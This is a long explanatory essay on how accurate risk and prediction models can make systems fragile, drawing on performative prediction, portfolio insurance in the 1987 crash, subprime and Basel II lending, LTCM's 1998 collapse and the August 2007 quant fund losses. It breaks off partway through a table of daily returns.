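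Cadenas and colleagues reply that the problem disappears if banks and regulators judge risk by VaR. Diversifying doesn't change the two banks' combined assets, so those assets are no more likely to fall short of what the banks need. At high confidence levels, diversification also lowers each bank's VaR. But VaR doesn't measure how many banks fail at the same time, so it leaves out the cost that Wagner identified.

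A lower VaR may make matters worse if it leads banks to borrow more. Suppose the diversified banks in the example take on debt until each is again 10% likely to fail, as a VaR limit might allow. That raises *d* from 10% to about 22% of *s*. Each bank is then as likely to fail as it was before it diversified, but both fail together 10% of the time instead of 1%. Diversification is not itself a model, but an accurate risk model could lead many banks to hold the same diversified portfolio and take on the same extra debt.

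### Designs tuned to expected shocks

A system can also become fragile because its designer has a good forecast of where shocks will occur. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle simulated a forest on a 32-by-32 grid. When a spark lands on a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it. The designer knows where sparks are likely to land and arranges the trees and firebreaks to maximize the average number of trees left standing.

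Adding trees to a randomly planted forest eventually becomes counterproductive, because a single fire can spread almost everywhere. The designed forest can be much denser, and on average trees still cover more than 90% of the sites after a spark. Its firebreaks are close together where sparks are common and far apart where they are rare, so most fires are small but a few are very large.

To see the trade-off in a simpler case, suppose a forester can afford enough firebreaks to divide a forest of 100 plots into 11 blocks. With evenly spaced firebreaks, any fire burns about nine plots. Then the forester gets an accurate map showing that 95% of sparks land in the northern half. She divides the north into ten blocks of five plots and leaves the south as a single block of 50. The average fire now burns only 7.25 plots, but one fire in 20 burns 50. If the weather changes and sparks become equally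 likely everywhere, the average rises to 27.5 plots, about three times as many as with even spacing.

Carlson and Doyle's forest has the same weakness. If sparks land evenly across a forest designed for a different pattern of sparks, large fires can become more common than small ones. A single tree growing in a firebreak can also let a fire cross it. A randomly planted forest is much less sensitive to such changes, although it burns more on average at the same density. Carlson and Doyle see similar patterns in power grids and computer networks, but they stress that their model is not a realistic representation of any particular system.

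The designer can avoid much of this fragility without giving up the map. Carlson and Doyle suggest planting fewer trees than the number that gives the highest yield. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) extended the model to a designer who accepts somewhat worse average results to avoid disasters, and found that very large fires become much rarer. They also point out that the original design risks ruin even if the designer makes no mistakes. The danger therefore comes partly from using an accurate forecast to maximise the average result.

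## Models that change what they predict

Forecasts by lenders and traders can change the defaults and prices they predict, unlike a forester's map of past sparks, which doesn't affect where the next spark lands.

The investor George Soros popularised the idea of reflexivity in financial markets. If banks lend freely because property looks safe, their lending pushes up property prices, and the higher prices make the loans look safer still. This can happen without a formal model, and the belief that property is safe can hold true for years before it fails.

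In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relationship that holds under one set of rules may not hold under another, because people adapt to the rules they live under. For example, data on household saving from before a government introduces state pensions are a poor guide to saving afterward. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, concerns statistics that carry rewards or penalties. If a government judges schools by exam results, teachers have a reason to drill pupils for the exam, and results can rise faster than learning.

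Reflexive beliefs can make themselves more accurate, at least for a while, whereas under Goodhart's law a statistic becomes less informative once people have a reason to influence it. The Lucas critique applies even to unpublished forecasts, because it doesn't depend on anyone trusting a forecast or wanting to manipulate it.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, turned the general idea into mathematics. Let *θ* stand for a model's settings and *D*(*θ*) for the cases that arise once people act on that model. Ordinary machine learning treats the cases as fixed, but here they depend on *θ*. If *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) is the model's error on a case *z*, its performative risk is

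PR(*θ*) = the average of *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) over cases drawn from *D*(*θ*)

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is each model's risk on the cases it would itself bring about. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the cases that the current one has brought about. Retraining a stable model on fresh data gives back the same model, but that model needn't be a good one.

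Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a bank that charges risky borrowers a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose that all borrowers are alike, that the bank's forecast of their default probability is *f*, and that the true probability is

*p* = 0.1 + 0.5*f*

If the bank starts with a forecast of 0%, 10% of borrowers default. It raises its forecast to 10%, and 15% default. At a forecast of 15%, 17.5% default. The forecasts converge to 20%, the only forecast that matches the default rate it produces, just as perceived and actual risk met at a fixed point in the theory of bank leverage.

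The final forecast is perfectly calibrated, because the bank expects 200 of 1,000 borrowers to default and 200 do. But only 100 would have defaulted if the bank had forecast none, so the forecast doubled the number of defaults.

The stable forecast isn't even the most accurate one. Score each borrower as 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, and measure error by the squared difference between score and forecast. The average error is

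PR(*f*) = *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = 0.1 + 0.3*f*

The average squared error is 0.16 at the stable forecast but only 0.10 at a forecast of zero. The zero forecast is too low, but it leads to fewer defaults, which makes outcomes easier to predict. The bank can't discover this from its own records, in which 20% of borrowers default and a forecast of zero would appear to raise the error from 0.16 to 0.20.

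Accuracy after deployment therefore can't show that a model is harmless. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains that stability is judged in hindsight on the data a model produced, while optimality depends on the data a different model would have produced. To learn about that data, the bank would have to experiment, for instance by offering lower rates to some borrowers at random. Better statistical checks on the existing forecasts won't help. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape outcomes even though no computationally feasible test can tell their predictions apart from the true outcomes.

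The problem is small when people respond only weakly to a forecast. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining then converges to a stable model close to the optimal one, if the error measure meets certain conditions. If the 0.5 in the example were 0.05, the stable forecast would be about 0.105 and the optimal one about 0.083, and default rates under the two would be almost identical. This guarantee does not hold when people respond more strongly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes a case in which methods that look for a stable model settle on the one with the highest performative risk.

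Forecasts can also be self-defeating. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of an epidemic warning, which may prompt public health measures that stop the disease from spreading. The warning then looks wrong because people acted on it. Predictions can be self-fulfilling and self-defeating at once. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app whose predictions affect both existing users and people who might join later. In the worst case, the existing users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so a developer who checks the predictions only against existing users is falsely reassured.

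This makes it harder to tell whether a model has improved. A risk model may have matched a bank's losses for years partly because of how it led the bank and its rivals to behave.

### When using a model makes it less true

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie has studied both effects in the market for options. An option gives its owner the right to buy (a call) or sell (a put) a share at a set price. In 1973, Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published a method, now called the Black–Scholes model, for calculating what an option should cost. It assumes that share prices follow a random walk with few extreme moves, and that traders can buy and sell continuously at no cost.

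On the day the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in April 1973, call options cost 30% to 40% more than the Black-Scholes model implied, according to MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity*. Traders who trusted the model sold the expensive options, and prices soon fell towards its figures. Fischer Black also sold traders price sheets, with instructions for spotting options that were cheap or expensive relative to one another. Trading on these gaps would have narrowed them, which may have helped the model pass its early statistical tests. But the new exchange also increased competition among sellers, so MacKenzie and Bamford can't say how much of the fall in prices was due to the model.

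Using a model can make it less accurate by creating conditions that contradict it, an effect called counterperformativity. This differs from ordinary error because the model might have stayed roughly right if fewer people had relied on it. One example is portfolio insurance, a trading strategy that the economist Hayne Leland devised in 1976.

A pension fund can limit its losses by buying put options on its shares, but these are expensive. Leland realised that the fund could imitate a put by moving money between shares and cash according to the Black–Scholes model. If interest rates are zero, the number of shares to hold for each share insured is

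*n* = N(*d*), where *d* = [ln(*S*/*K*) + *σ*²*T*/2]/(*σ*√*T*)

Here *S* is the current share price, *K* is the price at which the insurance takes effect, *σ* is yearly volatility, *T* is the time left in years, and N(*d*) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below *d*. For a fund that insures 100 shares for a year at a price of 90, with volatility of 20%, the formula gives:

| Share price | Shares held |
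|---|---|
| 100 | 73 |
| 95 | 64 |
| 90 | 54 |
| 85 | 43 |
| 80 | 31 |

The fund sells shares as prices fall to match the growing protection a real put would give it. An investor who is certain to use a put to sell at 90 is no longer affected by the share price and might as well hold cash. After a sudden 20% fall, the fund has to sell more than half of its shares. It buys them back when prices rise.

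One fund can do this without affecting the market. But the formula takes the share price as given, and when many funds sell together, they push the price down, which requires each of them to sell again. Unlike the bankers under a VaR limit, these funds can be forced to sell even if they have no debt.

### The crash of October 1987

Portfolio insurance spread quickly during the stock market boom of the 1980s. *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (stories.finance), by a member of the official inquiry, puts the value of the shares investors were insuring this way at $60 billion to $90 billion.

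That inquiry, by the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), found that the strategy had led funds to take more risk before the crash. Pension managers who adopted it typically put more money into shares, expecting to sell quickly if the market fell. The inquiry attributed this partly to an "illusion of liquidity" that ordinary trading had created.

The decline began on Wednesday 14 October, after the government reported a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than expected and members of Congress proposed ending tax benefits for corporate takeovers. On Monday 19 October, the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. S&P 500 futures, contracts that let investors trade the whole index at once, fell by 29%. Under the random walk that Black and Scholes assumed, the chance of the futures falling that far was about 1 in 10¹⁶⁰.

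According to the Presidential Task Force, portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of futures that Monday, more than 40% of futures trading by anyone other than market makers. Three of them also sold just under $2 billion of shares, a little less than a tenth of all sales on the New York Stock Exchange. Their formulas called for much more, between $20 billion and $30 billion over the few days of the crash. Other traders saw that these sales were coming and sold first.

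Shortly after noon the next day, Tuesday, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended futures trading, which stopped most of the portfolio insurers from selling. The Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, the insurers began selling again and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. This suggests that the insurers' selling was pushing prices down, but the closure also removed a cheaper alternative to buying shares and the very low futures prices that had been frightening investors.

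Other evidence makes portfolio insurance look less important. Shares were already expensive by historical standards, and a few mutual funds sold another $900 million of shares on the Monday. Markets in Tokyo and London fell almost 15% overnight. The inquiry thought they were reacting to New York, but investors everywhere may have been responding to the same doubts about high prices. Shiller's *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions* (1988) treats the strategy as one of several investor fashions that contributed to the crash. Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987* lists it among a handful of likely causes and concludes that it made the crash faster. Grundfest (1988), a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, remarked on how much the official studies disagreed.

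MacKenzie and Bamford are also cautious, writing that even in retrospect nobody can be sure how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash. Still, the case fits much of the general claim. The Black–Scholes model had passed its tests on ordinary days and gave funds a cheaper way to protect themselves, so some of them took more risk. Their selling probably deepened the crash, but the crash might have been large without it.

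The wider economy suffered little in the end, but the damage nearly spread much further. MacKenzie (2006) recounts in *An Engine, Not a Camera* that investors who had bought S&P futures owed about twenty times the usual daily sum that Monday night. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange opened the next morning only because a bank agreed, with three minutes to spare, to cover the last missing payments.

Before the 1987 crash, traders priced options on the same share with the same implied volatility, as the Black–Scholes model requires. Since then, implied volatility has varied with the option's strike price.

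Counterperformativity, in which using a model makes it less accurate, can also be useful. MacKenzie and Bamford report that the Options Clearing Corporation, which guarantees options traded on US exchanges, adopted a model in which extreme price moves are common. It did so to make such moves less likely, much as a warning about an epidemic may prevent one.

### Default models and subprime mortgages

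Portfolio insurers tried to follow their model, but they sold far less than its formulas required. In other cases, people learn what a model measures and change their behaviour in response. Two studies of lending tested how much this worsens the model's forecasts.

In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) studied American subprime mortgages, home loans to borrowers with poor credit records. They looked at loans for first-time home purchases from 1997 to 2006, using a database covering more than 90% of the subprime loans that lenders had securitized, or sold on to investors. Over that period, the share of new subprime loans that lenders securitized rose from about 30% to almost 85%.

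A lender who keeps a loan has good reason to find out whether the borrower's job is secure or the house is overvalued. Investors can't verify the lender's judgment on these things, so they price loans on recorded facts, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. A lender who plans to sell the loan gains little from investigating anything else. Borrowers who look the same on paper are then riskier than before, because nobody has screened out the worst of them.

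The interest rates fit this account. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in rates in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006. Rates for borrowers with the same credit score also became more alike, especially at low scores, where lenders' private impressions had mattered most.

Rajan and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict defaults on later loans within two years of issue. The model predicted too few defaults, and the shortfall grew as securitization increased. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores, large loans relative to the value of their homes, and little documentation of their income. As a check, they fitted a model to the earliest loans with little documentation. When they tested it on loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitization became so common, its errors averaged about zero.

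Falling house prices don't fully explain the model's errors, because it also predicted too few defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices were rising. When Rajan and colleagues regularly updated the model and included the later change in house prices, about half of the error remained. But securitization can't be the only reason mortgage default models fail, because they have also failed in periods when private firms securitized hardly any loans.

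### German banks and their own risk models

The second study has a stronger design, because it compares forecasts about the same borrower. From 2007, the Basel II rules allowed German banks to use their own models to help determine how much capital they needed. Under the standard approach, an ordinary unsecured business loan required the same capital however risky the borrower was, but under the new one, a lower estimated probability of default reduced the requirement.

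In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) examined loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 chose the new approach, and those 45 made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years each of these banks had some loans under the new rules and some under the old. The banks reported default estimates for both groups of loans, but only the estimates for loans under the new rules affected their capital.

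Suppose two banks lend to the same company in the same year, one under each set of rules. Both are estimating the same thing, the chance that the company defaults within a year. Behn and colleagues found that the estimates that counted towards capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't. Across all the loans of these 45 banks, the averages were:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
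| Estimated probability of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 1.9% to 2.6% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| Interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

Among the quarter of new-rule loans that looked safest, the banks estimated a default rate of 0.06%, but the actual rate was 0.53%. Using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of the new-rule loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The banks that adopted the new approach also increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that didn't.

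The models behind these estimates were slightly better at telling which borrowers would default than the models that supervisors had not yet approved. The approved models ranked borrowers well but underestimated the overall level of risk, and the capital rules depended on their estimate of that level.

### Misplaced confidence or gaming?

The German bankers charged more for the loans that their models rated as safer, even to the same company in the same year, which suggests that they knew the true risk and weren't simply trusting their models too much. The understatement was also larger for companies with low estimated risk, where a small reduction in the estimate lowers the capital requirement most, and for banks with less capital to spare. The evidence on interest rates is weaker than the rest, since Behn and colleagues had to infer the rates from companies' accounts and could do so for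 only a small part of the sample.

Competition for loans could have produced some of the same pattern even if no bank deliberately understated risk. Imagine that a company's true default probability is 2% and that three banks estimate it at 1%, 2% and 3%. The most optimistic bank offers the best terms and wins the loan, so the only estimate on record is 1%, although the three estimates were right on average. Consistent with this, banks didn't lower their estimates when existing loans moved to the new rules, and they understated risk more on loans made just after the reform than on loans made just before it. But a bank that wanted to avoid a supervisor's attention would also have left its old estimates alone. Behn and colleagues accept that some of the error may have been unconscious, but think that banks mostly used their discretion to reduce their capital requirements.

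Subprime lenders also responded to incentives, but they did so by no longer collecting information that no buyer would pay for, rather than by manipulating a model. In Rajan and colleagues' theory, this happens even if investors understand it perfectly and pay less for the loans. Actual investors seem to have been less well informed. Rating agencies let banks download their models for rating bundles of loans, and some banks searched automatically for the highest-paying bundle that would still earn a top rating. MacKenzie and Bamford found that subprime securities later defaulted at about a hundred times the rates that the agency Standard & Poor's had assumed in 2006. Banks could not have exploited the models on that scale unless others believed them.

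In both studies, the models became less accurate because of how people used them, while the capital and prices that depended on them didn't adjust. Neither study therefore supports the simplest version of the general claim, that an accurate model makes its users careless. Neither study measured how much worse a later crisis was as a result. The German banks had less capital than the rules intended, which left them more exposed to a large shock, but Behn and colleagues did not estimate how much the banks would have lost in one.

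The distinction matters to regulators because warning bankers not to trust their models won't help if they already know the estimates are too low. Behn and colleagues doubt that having supervisors build the models would solve the problem either, since banks would still adapt to whatever the models measured. They favour simpler rules that leave banks less discretion, although such rules would again require the same capital for safe and risky loans.

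## The near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management in 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for institutions and rich individuals. Its founder, John Meriwether, had led a celebrated group of bond traders at the investment bank Salomon Brothers. His partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, two of the economists behind the Black–Scholes model. The fund began trading in February 1994 and made high, steady profits for nearly four years. In August and September 1998 it lost most of its capital, and fourteen banks and securities firms took it over to prevent a sudden collapse.

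### A trade between two nearly identical bonds

LTCM looked for pairs of similar assets with different prices. The simplest pair was two US government bonds. In the 1990s the Treasury issued a new 30-year bond about every six months. Investors paid slightly more for the newest one because it was the easiest to sell, and most of this premium disappeared once a newer bond came out.

Krishnamurthy's *The bond/old-bond spread* (2002) gives an example in which the new bond yields 0.12 percentage points less than the previous one, and the gap should shrink to about 0.03 points by the next issue. (A lower yield means a higher price.) A fund can profit from this in three steps:

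1. It buys $100 million of the old bond with borrowed money, pledging the bond as collateral.
2. It borrows $100 million of the new bond from an investor and sells it.
3. When the Treasury issues the next bond, the fund sells the old bond, buys back the one it borrowed and returns it.

A change in general interest rates affects both bonds about equally, so a gain on one offsets a loss on the other. If the gap narrows as expected, the fund makes about $1.2 million, less the cost of borrowing the new bond. Krishnamurthy calculated that repeating the trade from June 1995 to May 1998 would have earned 0.87% a year after financing costs.

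Such a small profit is attractive only with leverage. Lenders usually asked a fund to put up about 2% of the price of a government bond. Suppose the fund sets aside another 2% to cover temporary losses. A $100 million position then requires $4 million of the fund's own money. At that leverage of 25, a profit of 0.87% becomes a return of about 22%. But if the gap widens by 0.09 points instead of narrowing, the fund loses $1.2 million, or 30% of that capital.

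*Arbitrage* (2006), a chapter of MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera*, describes an LTCM trade of this kind that involved swaps. In an interest-rate swap, two parties exchange interest payments, usually a fixed rate for one that follows the market. The swap spread is the gap between that fixed rate and the yield on a similar government bond. LTCM took a $5 billion position and made $35 million, or 0.7% of the position, within eight months. Because it had committed only $100 million to $125 million of its own capital, it earned a return of 28% to 35% on that capital.

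LTCM's traders believed that a position combining a bond and a swap was sure to profit if they could hold it until both expired. Holding on did not ensure a profit in the trade between old and new bonds, where borrowing the new bond cost most when the trade looked most attractive. Krishnamurthy found that repeating this trade lost 1.28% a year between May 1998 and November 1999, and that average profits over the whole period from 1995 were close to zero.

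### The fund's size and estimated risk

Most of the figures on LTCM come from two official inquiries. The first is *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which the heads of the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and two market regulators signed. The second is *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO). The daily risk estimate that LTCM gave its investors appears in Rahl's *Value-at-Risk*, a critical chapter by a fund manager.

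| | |
|---|---|
| Returns after fees, 1994 to 1997 | 20%, 43%, 41%, 17% |
| Capital at the end of 1997 | $4.7 billion |
| Assets at the end of 1997 | $129 billion |
| Leverage at the end of 1997 | 28 |
| Notional value of derivatives, August 1998 | $1.4 trillion |
| Estimated standard deviation of daily results | $45 million |

Notional value is the sum used to calculate payments on a derivative, so it is usually far larger than the amount at risk.

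MacKenzie's interviews with LTCM's partners support the daily estimate. Meriwether told him that the fund's risk model predicted a volatility of 14.5% a year, which on capital of $4.7 billion is about $43 million a day. Actual volatility before the crisis was 11%. The prediction was higher because the partners had deliberately made the model cautious. For example, five years of data showed correlations of 0.1 or less between the fund's positions, but the partners tested the portfolio with correlations of about 0.3.

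In August 1997 LTCM had assets of $126 billion and capital of $6.7 billion, a leverage ratio of about 19. At the end of the year it returned $2.7 billion to its investors without reducing its positions, which raised the ratio to 28. The GAO notes that this was similar to its ratios at the end of 1995 and 1996.

### August and September 1998

LTCM was first hurt by Salomon Brothers, which held many of the same positions. In early July, Salomon's new owner closed the firm's American arbitrage desk, which traded on price gaps like these. Costas Kaplanis, then Salomon's head of global arbitrage, told MacKenzie that the department assigned to sell the desk's positions sold them quickly because it was not accountable for the losses. The sales pushed prices against everyone with similar positions. By the end of July, LTCM's capital had fallen to $4.1 billion.

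On 17 August, Russia devalued the rouble and defaulted on debts in its own currency. Many traders had expected it to print money instead. LTCM had little money in Russia, but other funds and banks lost heavily there and sold other investments to raise cash. Investors around the world moved into safe assets that were easy to sell. In most of its pairs, LTCM owned the less popular asset and had sold the more popular one short, so it lost on both.

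On 21 August Long-Term Capital Management lost $550 million, about 12 times its estimated daily standard deviation of $45 million. It lost $1.8 billion over the whole month. If results on different days were unrelated, the standard deviation for a month of 21 trading days would be $45 million × √21, or about $206 million, which would make the August loss almost nine standard deviations.

Positions that had seemed unrelated lost money together. Richard Leahy, an LTCM partner, told MacKenzie in an interview that correlations between them jumped to about 0.7. LTCM had 13 major positions. If they were equally large and equally volatile, the formula for investors' shared errors implies that raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.7 would increase the portfolio's standard deviation by 43%. Even then, the August loss would have been about six standard deviations, so individual positions must also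 have moved much further than the model allowed. For instance, LTCM assumed that the US swap spread would typically move by 0.15 percentage points in a year, but its average in September was 0.23 points higher than in June and July.

On 2 September Meriwether faxed investors a letter that reported the losses and invited them to put in more money. The letter was on the internet within minutes, and traders became unwilling to buy anything that LTCM might soon have to sell. The fund owned a few "hurricane bonds", which insurers use to pass on the risk of storm damage. Their price fell by 20% that day, although the risk of hurricanes had not increased.

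LTCM and the firms it traded with passed collateral back and forth as the prices of their contracts changed. Once trading dried up, nobody could be sure what those prices were. The other firms chose prices that entitled them to more collateral, to protect themselves in case LTCM failed. This cost LTCM about $1 billion on stock-index options alone, nearly half of its September losses. MacKenzie compares this to a bank run, in which fear that the bank will fail helps cause the failure.

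On 20 September, officials from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank, visited LTCM to examine its positions. The fund lost another $500 million the next day. The officials feared that if LTCM defaulted, the firms it traded with would all rush to close their positions in markets that already had few buyers. LTCM estimated that its 17 largest trading partners would lose between $3 billion and $5 billion in total.

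The New York Fed brought LTCM's main creditors together, and on 23 September fourteen of them agreed to invest $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund. The original owners' remaining stake was worth about $400 million. MacKenzie reported in the London Review of Books in 2000 that the rescue used no public money and that the fourteen firms eventually made a profit.

### Leverage and careless lenders

The President's Working Group blamed excessive leverage and the lenders who had allowed it. Most lenders held enough collateral to cover what LTCM owed them on a given day, but not the losses they would suffer if prices moved before they could sell the collateral. They asked few questions because they trusted the partners' reputations and wanted the fund's business. GAO concluded that the lenders had failed to enforce their own standards. Regulators examined the lenders' practices after the crisis, so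 these findings are strong evidence of how LTCM borrowed so much, but they don't explain why so many apparently unrelated prices moved against the fund at once.

The Working Group also criticized the models, which relied on data from calm years and underestimated how much LTCM's own trades would affect prices. LTCM had spread its money across many countries but was making much the same bet in all of them. *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management* (Jorion, 2000) similarly found that the fund severely underestimated its risk because it relied on a short history and its risks were concentrated.

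MacKenzie thinks that neither leverage nor blind faith in models explains the crisis. He notes that the five largest American investment banks had an average leverage of 27 at the end of 1998, almost the same as LTCM's. Blaming leverage, he writes, is like blaming a plane crash on the plane having left the ground. But similar leverage was more dangerous at LTCM. The Securities and Exchange Commission told GAO that the securities firms' assets were less volatile than LTCM's, and the Working Group thought LTCM's exposure to certain market risks was probably several times that of a major dealer's trading portfolio.

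MacKenzie argues more convincingly that the partners did not have blind faith in their models. They had built many of them and knew their weaknesses. They tested the portfolio against a stock-market crash and the failure of European monetary union, and they could spot many of their trades without advanced mathematics. But they had based their safety margins on the same five years of data, so the margins were far too small for what happened in 1998.

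### Imitation and the "superportfolio"

MacKenzie himself attributes the near-collapse to a form of crowding. LTCM's success led other hedge funds and banks to copy its strategy, until together they held a "superportfolio" of overlapping positions. When some of them sold, prices moved against the rest, who then sold too.

Some traders copied the models as well as the trades. Richard Roll, who ran mortgage research at Goldman Sachs in the 1980s, watched less skilled traders infer the results of Meriwether's model from Salomon's purchases. They then adjusted their own models until they got similar results. Other firms found the same trades independently, and according to Kaplanis, many of the trades were common knowledge by August 1998.

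LTCM had expected other traders to step in when price gaps widened, since wider gaps meant larger profits later. Many sold instead, because nervous managers ordered them to, investors withdrew money, or their trading desks reached their VaR limits. The use of risk models therefore helped make the models wrong, much as happened with portfolio insurance in 1987. How much VaR contributed is uncertain. Jorion, who studied the capital that banks had to hold against market risk in 1998, disputes that official rules based on VaR made the crisis worse.

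The interviews are good evidence that rival firms held similar positions, because traders with no connection to LTCM also described those positions. They are weaker evidence of what caused the losses, because LTCM's former partners had reason to prefer an account in which other people's sales ruined a sound fund.

MacKenzie therefore tested the idea against prices. A general rush to safety should widen swap spreads everywhere, because swaps are riskier and harder to sell than government bonds. Sales by LTCM's imitators should widen spreads where LTCM had bet they would narrow, but hold them down where it had bet they would widen.

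| Country | LTCM's bet on the swap spread | Average, June–July | Average, September | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Fall | 0.41% | 0.64% | 0.23 |
| United Kingdom | Fall | 0.52% | 0.92% | 0.40 |
| France | Rise | 0.17% | 0.23% | 0.06 |
| Japan | Neutral | 0.34% | 0.41% | 0.07 |

Spreads rose much more where LTCM had bet they would fall, even in proportion to their starting levels. Stock-index options followed the same pattern. LTCM had sold long-dated options on five of the six indices that MacKenzie compared, and their implied volatility rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. It rose by less than 5 points on the Japanese index, where LTCM had sold none.

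These prices are hard to explain by a rush to safety alone, but it's impossible to tell from them who was selling. Nobody knows exactly what the imitators owned, so MacKenzie used LTCM's portfolio as a substitute. He acknowledges that the September run on LTCM would have affected the same prices in the same way. The data came from JWM Partners, the fund that succeeded LTCM.

As a further test, MacKenzie compared 1998 with the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which also sent investors into safe assets. JWM Partners had a similar portfolio to LTCM's but roughly broke even that month. MacKenzie's interviewees estimated that firms had perhaps a tenth as much capital in such trades as in 1998, so there were few positions to unwind. But JWM Partners also had lower leverage than LTCM, so the comparison supports the Working Group's explanation equally well.

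Krishnamurthy's data show that the new 30-year bond became unusually expensive to borrow in the autumn of 1998, a sign that many traders were still selling it short rather than abandoning the trade. Krishnamurthy does not settle how much of the wider gap was due to a shortage of traders' capital and how much to investors' greater demand for assets that were easy to sell.

Hardie raises a different objection, to MacKenzie's focus on arbitrage. In *The Sociology of Arbitrage*, a reply to an earlier article by MacKenzie, he argues for a stricter definition of the word. Under that definition, much of what traders call arbitrage resembles ordinary investing, and almost all investors depend on what other people do. This doesn't contradict the evidence of imitation, but it suggests that LTCM was less unusual than MacKenzie implies. Any popular investment could produce a superportfolio, with or without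 a mathematical model. Hardie and MacKenzie later co-wrote *A price is a social thing* (Beunza, Hardie and MacKenzie, 2006), which uses "arbitrage" in the traders' sense.

### Whether the case fits the claim

LTCM's models were good on ordinary days, but the evidence that they had improved is incomplete. At Salomon, Meriwether's group had replaced simple curve-fitting with more advanced models of bond yields by the late 1980s, and Roll thought the traders with better models made more money. Meriwether considered practical knowledge of the markets more important than mathematics. None of these accounts compares LTCM's overall risk model with an older one.

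Confidence in that model probably affected how much LTCM borrowed. The Working Group found that the partners used internal risk models to decide how much risk they could safely take, and nobody else effectively limited them. But the partners had other reasons to return capital and raise leverage. Eric Rosenfeld, one of the partners, told MacKenzie that good trades were becoming much harder to find, and higher leverage increased the return on each remaining dollar. Most lenders and imitators seem to have responded to the fund's profits and reputation rather than to its models.

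The higher leverage made the fund easier to ruin. LTCM lost about $4.2 billion, almost 90% of its capital, between January and September 1998. If it had kept the $2.7 billion it returned to investors, the same losses would have left it with more than $3 billion, and it might have avoided the September run. However, a fund with a cruder model could have borrowed just as much, so this calculation doesn't show that a better model increased the damage.

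A single fund also cannot show how often good models lead to ruin. LTCM attracted two official inquiries because it nearly collapsed. A fair test would also have to count funds with equally good models that kept larger buffers, and funds that borrowed heavily without such models.

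## The quantitative fund losses of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable computer-driven share funds reported losses of between 5% and 30%. Most of the losses came in three days, and the American stock market rose on two of them. Official inquiries had examined LTCM's positions, but these funds kept theirs secret, so Khandani and Lo, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used simulation to reconstruct the week in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007).

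### How a market-neutral fund works

A market-neutral fund buys shares that its model rates highly and sells short an equal value of shares that the model rates poorly. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, so the fund profits if their price falls. One simple rule bets that yesterday's extreme price moves will partly reverse. With four shares whose average return yesterday was zero, the fund's book might be:

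| Share | Yesterday's return | Today's position |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3% | $75 short |
| B | +1% | $25 short |
| C | −1% | $25 long |
| D | −3% | $75 long |

If all four shares rise by 2%, the fund gains $2 on C and D and loses $2 on A and B, so the direction of the market doesn't matter. If D recovers by 1% and A slips back by 1%, the fund makes $1.50, a return of 1.5% on capital of $100 or 6% on capital of $25. Khandani and Lo measure leverage by adding the long and short positions together and dividing by capital, which gives 2 with $100 of capital and 8 with $25.

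Suppose a rival with the same positions has to close them. It sells C and D, which fall by 2%, and buys back A and B, which rise by 2%. The first fund loses $4, or 16% of its capital at a leverage of 8. The average price change across the four shares is zero, so an index of them would show nothing unusual.

Many real funds held similar portfolios. Managers who test trading rules on the same historical data tend to find the same patterns, such as good returns on shares that are cheap relative to the company's accounts or that have recently risen. Some traditional stock-pickers had also started trading on these patterns. Many quantitative funds bought risk models from the same few vendors, including MSCI Barra and Northfield. Khandani and Lo think using the same models almost certainly gave the funds common exposures, and errors that funds share do not average out.

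A crowded strategy can lose money whether or not its model is any good. Khandani and Lo imagine several large funds that buy every share with an odd identification number and short every share with an even one. The rule has no value as a forecast, but if one of these funds closed its positions quickly, all the others would lose money.

### The losses day by day

Khandani and Lo applied the reversal rule to more than 3,600 American shares. The rule normally earns money by supplying liquidity, buying what others are in a hurry to sell. It loses money when prices keep moving in the same direction, as they may when someone liquidates a large portfolio. Its losses can therefore reveal a liquidation even when the seller is unknown.

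| | Reversal rule, leverage of 2 | Reversal rule, leverage of 8 | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
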